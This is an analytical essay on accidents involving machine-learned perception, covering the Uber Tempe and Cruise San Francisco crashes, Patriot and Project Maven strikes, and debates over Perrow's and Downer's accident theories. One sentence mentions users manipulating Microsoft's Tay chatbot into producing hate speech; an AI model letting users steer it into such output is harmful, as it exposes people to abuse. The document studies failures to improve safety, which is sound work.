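On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crosswalk where she crossed. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The car was travelling at 44 miles an hour when its radar first detected Herzberg, about 107 metres away. In its accident report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data.

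The software used cameras, radar and lidar to label each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal it assigned based on the label. For example, it usually assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and treated them as stationary.

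| Seconds before impact | Label (probably learned) | Predicted path (at least partly written rules) | Car's response (written rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8–2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
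| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Detects an emergency and holds back braking for 1 second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually |

The division into learned and written parts is an inference. The NTSB mentions machine learning only when describing such systems in general. Trained models are the usual way to label objects in sensor data, while the report describes the braking response as explicit conditions with numerical limits.

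The unstable label made the software lose its prediction because of a written rule. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software stopped using an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. Suppose a person is 4 metres from the car's path and walks towards it at 1.4 metres per second. After one second, she is 2.6 metres away, and software that has kept both positions can calculate that she will reach the path in another 1.9 seconds. Software that has kept only the latest position cannot calculate her speed, so it cannot predict that she will move.

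The rule works well enough if labels are stable, because an object that has only just appeared has no history to use. It also does little harm if a wrong label changes only once. In Tempe, the label changed so often that the software kept predicting Herzberg's path from scratch. Even when the label briefly stayed the same, the goal assigned to it led to a wrong prediction. The software predicted that the "bicycle" would travel along the next lane, while Herzberg was pushing it across the road.

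The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Even a correct label might not have been enough, because the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk and had to track them continuously to predict that they would cross. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their operators reported occasionally meeting people who crossed in the middle of a block.

### Braking that came too late

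Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second squared each second. When it detected an emergency, it held back its braking for one second. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

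If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision after that second, the car braked. Otherwise, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, but did not brake to the limit just to reduce the severity of the impact.

Even without the suppression, Uber's car would have hit Herzberg. When braking builds up at the permitted rate, a car needs 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. If the car had started braking this way 1.2 seconds before the impact, it would have hit her at roughly 33 to 35 miles an hour instead of 39. The best chance of avoiding her was in the previous four seconds, while the labels were changing.

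The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. The system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Slowing the car slightly could have been enough, since the police calculated that she needed to walk only another 2.1 feet, which takes about half a second at an ordinary pace.

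The engineers switched off the Volvo system when Uber's was running because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and because the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. This prevented those interactions but also removed a safeguard that did not depend on Uber's labels. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to set priorities for the brakes, which allowed both systems to stay on.

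That left the operator as the only backup. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and looked back at the road about 1 second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

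Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, ended action suppression and allowed hard braking to lessen an impact. Uber told investigators that when it ran a newer version on the recorded sensor data, the software labelled Herzberg correctly from about 88 metres away and started braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact. The test does not show which change mattered most, because the new version also recognised her better.

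In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Macrae (2022) analysed 48 public documents about the crash and connected it to Perrow's ideas of complexity and coupling. He calls the sequence from wrong label to missing prediction to late response a "failure cascade". He describes action suppression as a "disruption amplifier", which let an ordinary event, a person crossing a road, become critical. He calls the discarding of earlier positions "hazard masking".

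Macrae also examines how Uber staffed and tested its cars. Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one a few months before the accident, and it had no routine system for checking whether the remaining operator was watching the road. It could also put new software on public roads without first running a defined set of track tests that the software had to pass. Macrae calls his framework provisional because it rests on a single accident. One accident is not enough to estimate how often unstable labels cause harm, but in this case the effect of a recognition error depended on decisions about braking rules and staffing.

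### A wrong position in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the lane of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and then dragged her about 6 metres. Cruise (2024) published a technical review of the accident by the engineering firm Exponent, with many passages blacked out. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined the review's scattered timelines into one and identified the prediction of the pedestrian's movement as machine-learned. The other entries in the right-hand column below are inferences.

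| Seconds from the taxi's impact | What happened | Part involved |
|---|---|---|
| −7.7 | The software predicts that the pedestrian will cross the taxi's lane, and the taxi keeps accelerating | Learned prediction |
| −4.8 | Predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian are consistent with a collision, but the software does not consider one | Probably a design choice |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | None |
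| −2.0 | The software loses continuous track of her | Probably learned perception |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, 6.5 metres ahead | None |
| −0.25 | The software sends commands to brake and steer | Unclear |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side collision | Unclear |
| 1.78 | The taxi comes to a stop | Probably written rule |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath | Probably written rule |
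| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a gradual stop | Probably written rule |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good | None |

Cruise's software was designed to stop the car at once after some kinds of collision and to pull over, out of traffic, after others. Exponent found that the software had tracked the pedestrian's position inaccurately, so it registered a side collision and began to pull over, dragging the pedestrian. The taxi was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its stored map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not treat the spot as a stopping place.

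After a collision, Cruise's software treated all objects other than vehicles in the same way, so its response did not depend on whether it had labelled the woman a pedestrian. The changing label that mattered so much in Tempe would have made no difference at this stage. However, the response still depended on the object's position. A narrow interface can therefore contain one kind of recognition error while letting another through.

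The software also had little chance to correct its error. The taxi partly hid the pedestrian from the lidar. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Remote assistants connected within 5 seconds of the impact, but by then the taxi was already pulling over. It had waited only a twentieth of a second after stopping before it moved again.

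The woman's body kept one wheel from turning in step with the others, and the software responded to the mismatch by putting the taxi in a degraded mode that brought it to a stop. Otherwise, it might have dragged her for up to 30 metres. Nobody had designed the wheel sensors to detect a trapped person, so the interaction that limited the harm was unplanned.

Exponent and Koopman disagree about how much to expect of the software before the impact. Exponent argues that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the pedestrian. It estimates that people need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react to an expected hazard, and she landed in the lane only 0.78 seconds before the taxi reached her. But it also calculates that the taxi would have avoided her completely if it had braked at that moment. Koopman points out that a computer can react faster than a person, and that the taxi had recorded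 the Nissan hitting someone in the next lane 2 seconds earlier. Koopman's case is stronger if the standard is what the machine could have done with its own data.

In November 2023, Cruise filed a recall with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, stating that its collision detection software could make a car pull over when it should have stayed still. The design fault came to light in one unusual accident but was present throughout the fleet, and the recall covered 950 vehicles.

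### Misclassification by written rules

Hand-written software can misclassify a target just as badly. In March 2003, a Patriot battery's software classified a British Tornado aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew shot it down, killing both airmen. In April, another battery shot down an American F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a missile, killing the pilot. Ding traces these shootdowns partly to a weakness that exercises had already exposed. Engineers could read the Patriot's classification criteria afterwards and see which aircraft might also match them. But the crews, like operators of a learned system, had only seconds to question a classification that looked certain.

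### The school in Minab

The Decoder reported that the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, resulted from an error in target databases. The strike is sometimes grouped with failures of military AI because the American campaign used AI to help select targets. But the reported error is evidence against a mistake by a learned recogniser, and it does not establish that any other learned component contributed.

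A wrong database entry can mislead a person with a paper map as easily as a program. To show that machine learning played a part, investigators would need records of what the software did with the entry. A trained model might have moved the building up a list of targets, or produced targets too quickly for analysts to check the site against recent images. Each of these claims would need separate evidence, as would the claim that a model mistook a school for a military building.

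### A vehicle that people had missed

A 2019 strike in Syria is more clearly linked to learned perception. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the strike, which took place as American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. Detection software from Project Maven found a vehicle that human observers had overlooked, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

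If this account is right, the detector correctly identified a vehicle, and an accuracy test would count that as a success. The mistake was to treat the people in the vehicle as a threat, and the account does not attribute that judgement to the software. The detection still contributed to the outcome, because without it the men might have driven on unnoticed.

### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

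In the same investigation, published in November 2026, Shabibi and the civilian harm monitor Airwars looked for a broader effect in Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the version on Airwars' website, dates the software's arrival at an airbase there to December 2017, based on Katrina Manson's reporting. The software's developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Airwars compared alleged American strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, from which the deaths per strike can be calculated.

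| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum estimate of civilian deaths more than tripled, but much of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The software could still have contributed to this part of the increase, because finding targets faster could lead to more strikes.

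The rise in the share of harmful strikes is weak evidence that the risk per strike increased. The share rose from one in seven (about 9 of 64 strikes) to one in five (about 31 of 153). If the risk per strike had not changed, chance would produce a gap at least this large about three times in ten.

The rules for strikes had also loosened shortly before Maven arrived, when President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where strikes no longer had to meet the earlier standard of near certainty. The looser rules therefore covered only part of the period before Maven, but much more of the period after. Maven's integration lead told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American conflicts of the time, so experience there may not apply elsewhere.

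A fairer test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. But the number of strikes that used Maven is classified, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which ones did. According to Bot Mutiny, the investigation calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. Its narrower finding, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, is well supported by the figures, but they do not show that Maven increased harm.

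### Drones that choose their own targets

No published investigation of an autonomous drone's mistake appears to be as detailed as the Uber or Cruise accounts. A convincing one would have to show that the drone's own recogniser selected the target, that the target was the wrong kind of object, and that no operator had chosen it first. Video of a drone hitting a civilian car could perhaps show that the target was wrong, but not how it was selected, since a person may have steered the drone.

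The lack of such cases is weak evidence that the errors are rare. Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornet munitions in about three months. If the software alone had chosen the target in a tenth of those attacks and had been wrong 1 percent of the time, about 10 attacks would have been on the wrong target. Those two rates are invented, but even a fairly accurate recogniser would produce errors at this scale. The drone also normally destroys its own recordings when it hits something.

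### Where recognition met a rule

In both car accidents, perception errors became more serious when another part of the software used perception's output. Uber's path prediction depended on a stable label, and Cruise's collision response depended on an accurate position. Neither investigation found a broken sensor or a crashed program, although Cruise's map contained an error. Whether such sequences count as system accidents in Perrow's sense depends on what people could have anticipated.

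Rules that engineers had added for good reasons made both accidents worse. Uber delayed braking to avoid false alarms, and Cruise's taxi pulled over to clear the road. Each rule reduced one risk by accepting another, and whether that was justified depended on how often the recogniser was right. A short braking delay prevents many dangerous stops if 99 of every 100 emergency alarms are false, but it is much harder to justify if half of them are real. Weapon designers face a similar choice when they decide how many consecutive frames must show a target before the weapon attacks.

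Such a handover problem can also arise without learning. A hand-written classifier that kept switching between "vehicle" and "bicycle" would also have erased Herzberg's earlier positions. Learning probably makes it harder for engineers to predict when the switching will occur. A person pushing a bicycle at night combines features of two classes, and nobody could have worked out from the model's weights how it would label her from one moment to the next.

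### Accidents that stay out of the record

The best-documented cases are not a fair sample, because they happened on public roads, in vehicles full of recording equipment, under regulators who could demand answers. Longer investigations also tend to uncover more contributing factors, so an accident with a detailed report may look more complex than one that an army explains briefly.

Even on public roads, companies do not always disclose what they know. Cruise's leadership knew about the dragging by the morning after the San Francisco accident, but the company showed journalists a video that left it out and did not mention it in its first written report to NHTSA. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, and that staff had played or tried to play the full video for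 the regulators. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the accident.

Military secrecy leaves much larger gaps. Maven's role in the Barisha strike became public only in 2026, seven years later, through Manson's book. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. Airwars can still collect local reports of deaths, but these reports do not show what software the attackers used.

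Armies also have more reason to investigate some errors than others. Suppose a recogniser causes 10 attacks on friendly troops and 100 on civilian vehicles, and investigators examine 8 of the attacks on troops but only 5 of those on civilian vehicles. Most of the investigated errors would then involve friendly troops, even though attacks on civilian vehicles were ten times as common. Engineers who retrained the recogniser on those 13 cases would mainly teach it to avoid attacking friendly troops.

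## Component failure, system accident or something else

An investigator who calls the Uber crash a component failure will ask for a better recogniser, while one who calls it a system accident will examine the connections between the software's parts. An investigator could also conclude that every part worked as its designers had specified, or that the engineers acted on a reasonable belief that turned out to be false. The same choice arises when a weapon's network mistakes a tractor for a tank.

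### A wrong label as a component failure

On the simplest view, a network that mislabels a target has failed like any other part. Engineers measured its error rate beforehand, and a wrong label leads to a shot through the same steps as a correct one. If the network wrongly flags 1 percent of civilian vehicles and the weapon examines 500 of them, the designers should expect about five wrong attacks. They can't predict which vehicles it will attack, but they know how each attack will unfold.

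Perrow's examples in *Normal Accidents* support this view. In one, a crane drops its load on a boiler. This is not part of the planned sequence, but Perrow does not count it as a complex interaction, because the crane operator can see the danger and usually avoids carrying loads over the boiler. The effects of a wrong label are even easier to understand, because they follow the planned sequence.

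The measured rate may not hold in use, for example in snow. The designers would then be wrong about how often the accident happens but right about how it happens, so it would still be a component failure.

### The same label combined with other failures

In a system accident, a wrong label is one of at least two failures that interact in a way nobody anticipated. Perrow describes a false alarm at NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America. A device there continually sent test messages to other command posts to confirm that the line was open. The messages had the same format as a real warning, with a zero in the space for the number of missiles. A faulty chip costing 46 cents changed the zero to a 2. A wrong digit in a test message would normally be harmless, but this one made the message look like a warning of an attack, and NORAD had no monitor showing what it was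 sending. Staff knew that the alarm was false because neither satellites nor radar had detected a launch.

A recogniser's errors could combine in a similar way. Suppose it briefly labels a bus as a military truck. Another program, designed on the assumption that labels are reliable, then marks the road as a supply route and lowers the score needed for an attack there from 0.9 to 0.55. The recogniser wrongly scores the next vehicle, a family car, at 0.6, which is now enough for an attack, though neither error would have caused one alone.

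Whether an accident involves one failure or several can depend on where an analyst draws the lines between parts. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'* points out that the interface between two parts can count as a part, so a badly designed interface would be another failed component. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, encourage analysts to repeat parts of their assessment with the lines in different places.

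Machine learning makes it harder to distinguish component failures from system accidents because it can remove the boundaries between components. If separate programs detect, classify and predict, a fault in how they exchange data counts as an interaction between components. If a single network does all three, the same fault lies inside one component, so the accident counts as a component failure even though it is just as surprising. Analysts could avoid this by setting the boundaries before any accident, for example at the points where engineers can test one component without the others.

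### When every part works as specified

Dulac and colleagues argue that an accident can happen without any part failing. Their example is the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent. The software interpreted the signals as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both worked correctly, but the designers had not considered how the legs would affect the software. Dulac and colleagues add that most software-related accidents can be traced to mistaken requirements, with the program doing exactly what its programmers intended.

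One definition of reliability is the probability that a component satisfies its specified behaviour over time and under given conditions. This definition is awkward for a neural network. Suppose a contract requires 95 percent correct labels on a set of test images, and the network achieves 96 percent. When it later labels a tractor as a tank, someone could argue that it has not failed, because the contract allows for some errors.

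That argument would also rule out ordinary component failures. A valve may meet a requirement to stick no more than once in 1,000 uses, but it has still failed when it sticks. Similarly, the tractor was still mislabelled as a tank, even though nobody could have specified the correct behaviour in terms of pixels.

The case that no part failed is stronger when whether an output is right or wrong depends only on how another part uses it. In the earlier sensor fusion example, the heated decoy's score of 0.54 made the weapon fire because somebody had chosen the threshold for an older camera. The score itself was not a sensor error. Similarly, engineers cannot say how often a label may safely change until they know how the next program responds to a change.

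Perrow could reply that his idea of a component is broader than Dulac and colleagues suggest. *Normal Accidents* includes design, procedures, operators and the environment among the components that can fail, so by his definition the Mars lander did have a failed component, its design. The dispute is then partly about the meaning of "component". *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) avoids it by counting harm from interacting components as a system failure even if no specific component has failed.

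The choice of words still affects what engineers do. If they think of safety as the absence of component failures, they will mainly try to make the recogniser more accurate. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) criticises many approaches to AI for confusing safety with better functionality. Better functionality can make a system less safe, as in the earlier example of a drone crew that knew the old recogniser's errors but did not anticipate those of a more accurate version.

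### Reasonable beliefs that prove false

John Downer uses the term "epistemic accident" for an accident that happens because a technological assumption proves wrong, even though there had been good reasons to hold it. His main case is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot strip of its fuselage at 24,000 feet over Hawaii on 28 April 1988. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the plane.

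Downer explains that this surprised engineers because they believed that fatigue cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them, and that straps in the aircraft's skin would limit any rupture to a small flap. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. Boeing had pressurised and depressurised a section of fuselage 150,000 times, twice as many times as the design life required, without producing a major crack.

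But the test section was new, properly bonded and kept in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft dated from 1969 and flew in warm, salty air. Flaws in its bonding had let salt water seep between the metal sheets. Many tiny cracks formed along a row of rivets and suddenly joined into one too long for the straps to stop.

In Perrow's terms, this was a component failure accident, because a single structure failed from a known cause, metal fatigue. Perrow regards such accidents as avoidable in principle. Downer (2019) disagrees in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*. He argues that testers can control only a limited number of conditions, while the number that might matter is potentially infinite, so they can never be certain that a test represents the real world. He gives the example of a genetically modified bacterium that American regulators had tested only in sterile soil. When researchers added waste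 containing the live bacterium to soil with its normal organisms, the wheat growing there died within two weeks.

Engineers measure the misperception rate on test images. To apply that rate in the field, they must also assume that those images resemble what the weapon will encounter. The need for this assumption weakens the claim that a misperception is an ordinary component failure because "its rate was measured".

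An accident is epistemic only if the mistaken belief behind it was reasonable. Downer says that if regulators overlooked living soil again and a disaster followed, it would not be an epistemic accident. Engineers have long known that networks do worse in unfamiliar conditions, so an accident caused by a recogniser failing in snow because nobody tested it there would not qualify either. Shaya's radar experiment is a better candidate, because adding steep-angle images of 30 vehicle types made the network worse at recognising ten others, and an engineer could reasonably have expected the extra images to be harmless.

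Downer contrasts epistemic accidents with Perrow's normal accidents. The last column of the table extends the comparison to a fleet of weapons that share one network.

| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident | Error of a network shared by a fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it is more likely | Complex, tightly coupled systems | Highly innovative systems | Conditions missing from the training data |
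| Will it recur? | Probably not in the same form | Probably, until experts correct the belief | Probably, since every copy has the same weights |
| Does it challenge engineering knowledge? | Rarely | Yes | Sometimes, but often it only exposes a gap in the data |
| Can engineers learn from it? | Very little | A great deal | A great deal, if a recording survives |

Downer thinks the combination of faults at Three Mile Island might never recur, even if the plant ran for another ten thousand years. But if Flight 243 had not failed when it did, another 737 of similar age would probably have failed in the same way soon afterwards. A network's errors are more like the Flight 243 failure. If one drone misidentifies a certain kind of tractor, other drones running the same network probably will too.

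The contrast about learning is less clear-cut. *Accidents, Normal* supports it with a friendly-fire case in which two American fighters shot down two helicopters carrying peacekeeping officials after many small mistakes. The military took hundreds of corrective steps, most of them irrelevant to the cause. But NORAD did learn from its false alarm. It changed the format of its test messages and installed monitors to show what it was sending, which should prevent other faults from causing the same confusion.

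Learning from epistemic accidents also depends on finding out what happened. After a de Havilland Comet airliner crashed into the sea in 1954, investigators could not find the cause, which was stress concentrated at the corners of its square windows. A second Comet crashed from the same cause four months later. A drone that destroys its own recordings creates the same problem. Downer also attributes airliners' safety partly to manufacturers keeping to similar designs, so that old lessons still apply. Frequent retraining removes some of this advantage, because a lesson about one set of weights may not hold for the next.

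### Opacity presented as complexity

Several researchers have applied Perrow's theory to AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that applying the theory to a particular AI deployment requires an account of the relevant interactions, which is a useful standard for such work. Three of the best-known attempts give only a partial account.

In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, Maas (2018) argues that emerging AI systems meet all of Perrow's criteria. His evidence for complexity mostly concerns opacity: many algorithms are black boxes, software contains bugs, and nobody can test every situation. He also writes that it is impossible to prove formally how a network will behave, but Katz and colleagues had published such proofs for the small ACAS Xu networks the year before.

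Maas says that AI systems suffer from common-mode failures because it can be unclear whether an error came from a sensor, the training data or an attacker. This uncertainty makes errors hard to diagnose, but a common-mode failure in Perrow's sense requires a single cause that disables several parts, whether or not that cause is easy to find.

Maas is more convincing about coupling. He makes an exception for decisions that people carry out slowly, such as prison sentences, because they have time to notice errors. Battlefield decisions happen too fast for that. He also describes a genuine unplanned interaction, in which two opponents' systems react to each other and escalate a conflict, much as trading programs have caused sudden crashes in financial markets. But programs with hand-written rules could escalate a conflict in the same way.

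Bianchi and colleagues also treat opacity as complexity, and they are inconsistent about coupling. They first write that AI systems fulfil "exactly the criteria" of Perrow's theory, then that current models are not tightly coupled because few systems connect one model to another. Having few connections also does not make a system loosely coupled, because coupling depends on the amount of slack between the connected parts.

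The examples Bianchi and colleagues give are closer to Perrow's concerns than their general argument is. Children were able to order toys through Amazon's voice assistant Alexa without their parents' knowledge because the assistant could spend money. The software may have recognized every word correctly. For a language model connected to a self-driving car's controls, Bianchi and colleagues suggest a screen that asks the user to confirm an action. This would add slack without requiring anyone to understand the network.

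Williams and Yampolskiy offer a scoring system in which an analyst rates coupling as low, medium or high and interactions as linear, moderate or complex, and a table converts the two ratings into a risk of system accident. They apply it to a robot vacuum cleaner, the fictional computer HAL-9000 and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users manipulated into producing hate speech in 2016. Tay receives the highest rating, "catastrophic", although the worst damage they list for it is a loss of reputation. They concede that the line between linear and complex is subjective, because a process that confuses a beginner can seem linear to someone with experience.

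In a short passage on autonomous weapons, Williams and Yampolskiy write that these weapons increase the danger of normal accidents because the potential harm is much greater, not because they provide "new kinds of failure". They add that more complexity and autonomy make such accidents possible, but they do not identify any interaction that learning would introduce.

However, their paper contains the clearest example in any of the three. Adaptive controllers, which engineers developed decades ago, adjust their own settings while they run, and this can lead to a behaviour called "bursting". During a long quiet period, the inputs vary too little to determine the right settings, so the settings drift until the controller suddenly begins to oscillate. The oscillation supplies the missing information, the settings recover and the system becomes stable again.

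Bursting is an unplanned interaction between the adjustment of a controller's settings and the machine under control, so it cannot occur when the settings are fixed. It might occur in a weapon that changed its weights during a mission, but not in a recogniser with frozen weights. The example therefore supports a narrower claim than "AI systems are complex".

### Known rates and unknown sequences

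Engineers may know that a recogniser errs in 1 percent of cases without being able to predict any particular error. This unpredictability alone does not meet Perrow's definition, which concerns unfamiliar or unplanned sequences. Ordinary parts are unpredictable in the same way, since an engineer may know how often a type of valve sticks but not when a given valve will stick. Under Perrow's definition, the question is whether the engineer can work out what happens after it sticks.

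A recogniser's error rate may not be enough to work out how often several errors will occur together. Suppose a weapon fires only if three frames in a row show a target, and the network wrongly reports one in 1 percent of frames. If the errors are independent, three consecutive frames will all be wrong one time in a million. But if an odd shadow stays in view, so that each error has a 90 percent chance of repeating in the next frame, all three will be wrong about 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.8 percent of the time. That is about 8,000 times as often, although the error rate per frame has not changed.

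Requiring three frames protects the weapon against intermittent errors. In Tempe, such errors caused the harm because each change of label erased the history of the pedestrian's movement. Two networks with the same error rate can therefore cause different accidents, depending on how their errors are spread over time and how the next program handles them.

Perrow's definition of complex interactions in *Normal Accidents* is broad enough to include this one, since it covers both unintended interactions and those that are "intended but unfamiliar". The designers intended the firing rule to use the recogniser's output, but they may be unfamiliar with how the rule responds to persistent errors. Once they have measured how long errors last, the interaction is familiar and the accident counts as a component failure. A learned component adds interactive complexity only to the extent that such dependencies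 remain unknown.

### Scoring Perrow's eight features

The table below compares a learned recogniser with a rule-based one that does the same job in the same weapon. The scores are judgements, like those of Williams and Yampolskiy, and they apply only to the change from rules to learning. The last column shows whether the effect can occur while the weights are frozen.

| Feature | Effect of learning | Reason | With frozen weights? |
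|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Raised | Training can tie a vehicle's label to the ground beside it | Yes |
| Common-mode connections | Raised | Separate suppliers may unknowingly share training images or a base model | Yes |
| Interconnected subsystems | Lowered | One network can replace several stages that exchanged signals | Yes |
| Limited substitutions | Unchanged | Nothing can replace either kind of recogniser during an attack | – |
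| Feedback loops | Raised | A model's outputs can shape its successor's training data | No |
| Multiple and interacting controls | Raised | Retraining for one type of vehicle can change the results for others | No |
| Indirect information | Raised | The score can stay high for an object of an unknown type | Yes |
| Limited understanding | Raised | Nobody can read from the weights what counts as a tank | Yes |

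Machine learning increases six of Perrow's features of interactive complexity. The count doesn't show how much more complex the weapon becomes, because Perrow gives no weights for the features and some of the effects may be tiny. Feedback loops and interacting controls matter only when engineers retrain the model, so an army can limit both by freezing it. Machine learning also reduces one feature, but safeguards can reverse this, because a detector for unfamiliar images adds new signals between parts.

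Opacity belongs mainly in the last row. Perrow considered it relevant and warned that industrial processes are especially vulnerable when people know that they work but not why, so Maas is right to mention it, as are Bianchi and colleagues. But opacity is one of eight features, and it describes what people know about a part, while most of the others describe how parts affect each other.

### Four readings of the Uber crash

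Each description of the crash in Tempe identifies a different fault and leads to a different repair.

| Reading | What went wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Component failure | The recogniser never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian | Train it on more images of people pushing bicycles at night |
| System accident | Changing labels, lost history, delayed braking and an inattentive operator combined | Remove links between the parts and add a backup that does not depend on the labels |
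| No failed part | The prediction and braking rules worked as written, but the requirements were wrong | Require the car to slow down whenever it cannot predict an object's path |
| Epistemic accident | Engineers believed that labels would be stable and that people would cross at crosswalks | Test these beliefs against driving records and revise the design |

The component failure reading is too narrow, because even a correct label might not have saved Herzberg. The epistemic reading also has a weakness. Uber's operators had reported people crossing in the middle of a block, so the belief about crosswalks was not reasonable by the time of the crash. The belief about stable labels may have been reasonable, but Uber could have checked it by counting how often labels changed.

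The crash resembles a system accident because several faults combined and the engineers probably did not foresee how a changing label would affect the prediction. But *Accidents, Normal* describes the typical system accident as one in which nobody did anything seriously wrong. Uber's lax supervision of its operators does not fit that description. Perrow excluded Bhopal and *Challenger* on similar grounds, and he might have excluded this crash too.

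The "no failed part" reading best explains the software's behaviour between the first detection and the impact, but the operator's inattention is also needed to explain why nobody intervened. Its remedy is also the most demanding, since engineers must decide what the car should do when its recogniser is unsure. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) recommends traditional risk management for linear pathways to harm. For non-linear ones, its suggestions include System-Theoretic Process Analysis, Leveson's method for finding commands that would be dangerous if a controller gave, withheld or mistimed them. In Tempe, analysts could have started from a withheld braking command and looked for possible causes without assuming that a part had broken.

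The four remedies are compatible, and Uber's later changes drew on several of them. The only change with separate evidence behind it is leaving the Volvo's own emergency braking switched on, which Volvo's simulations support.
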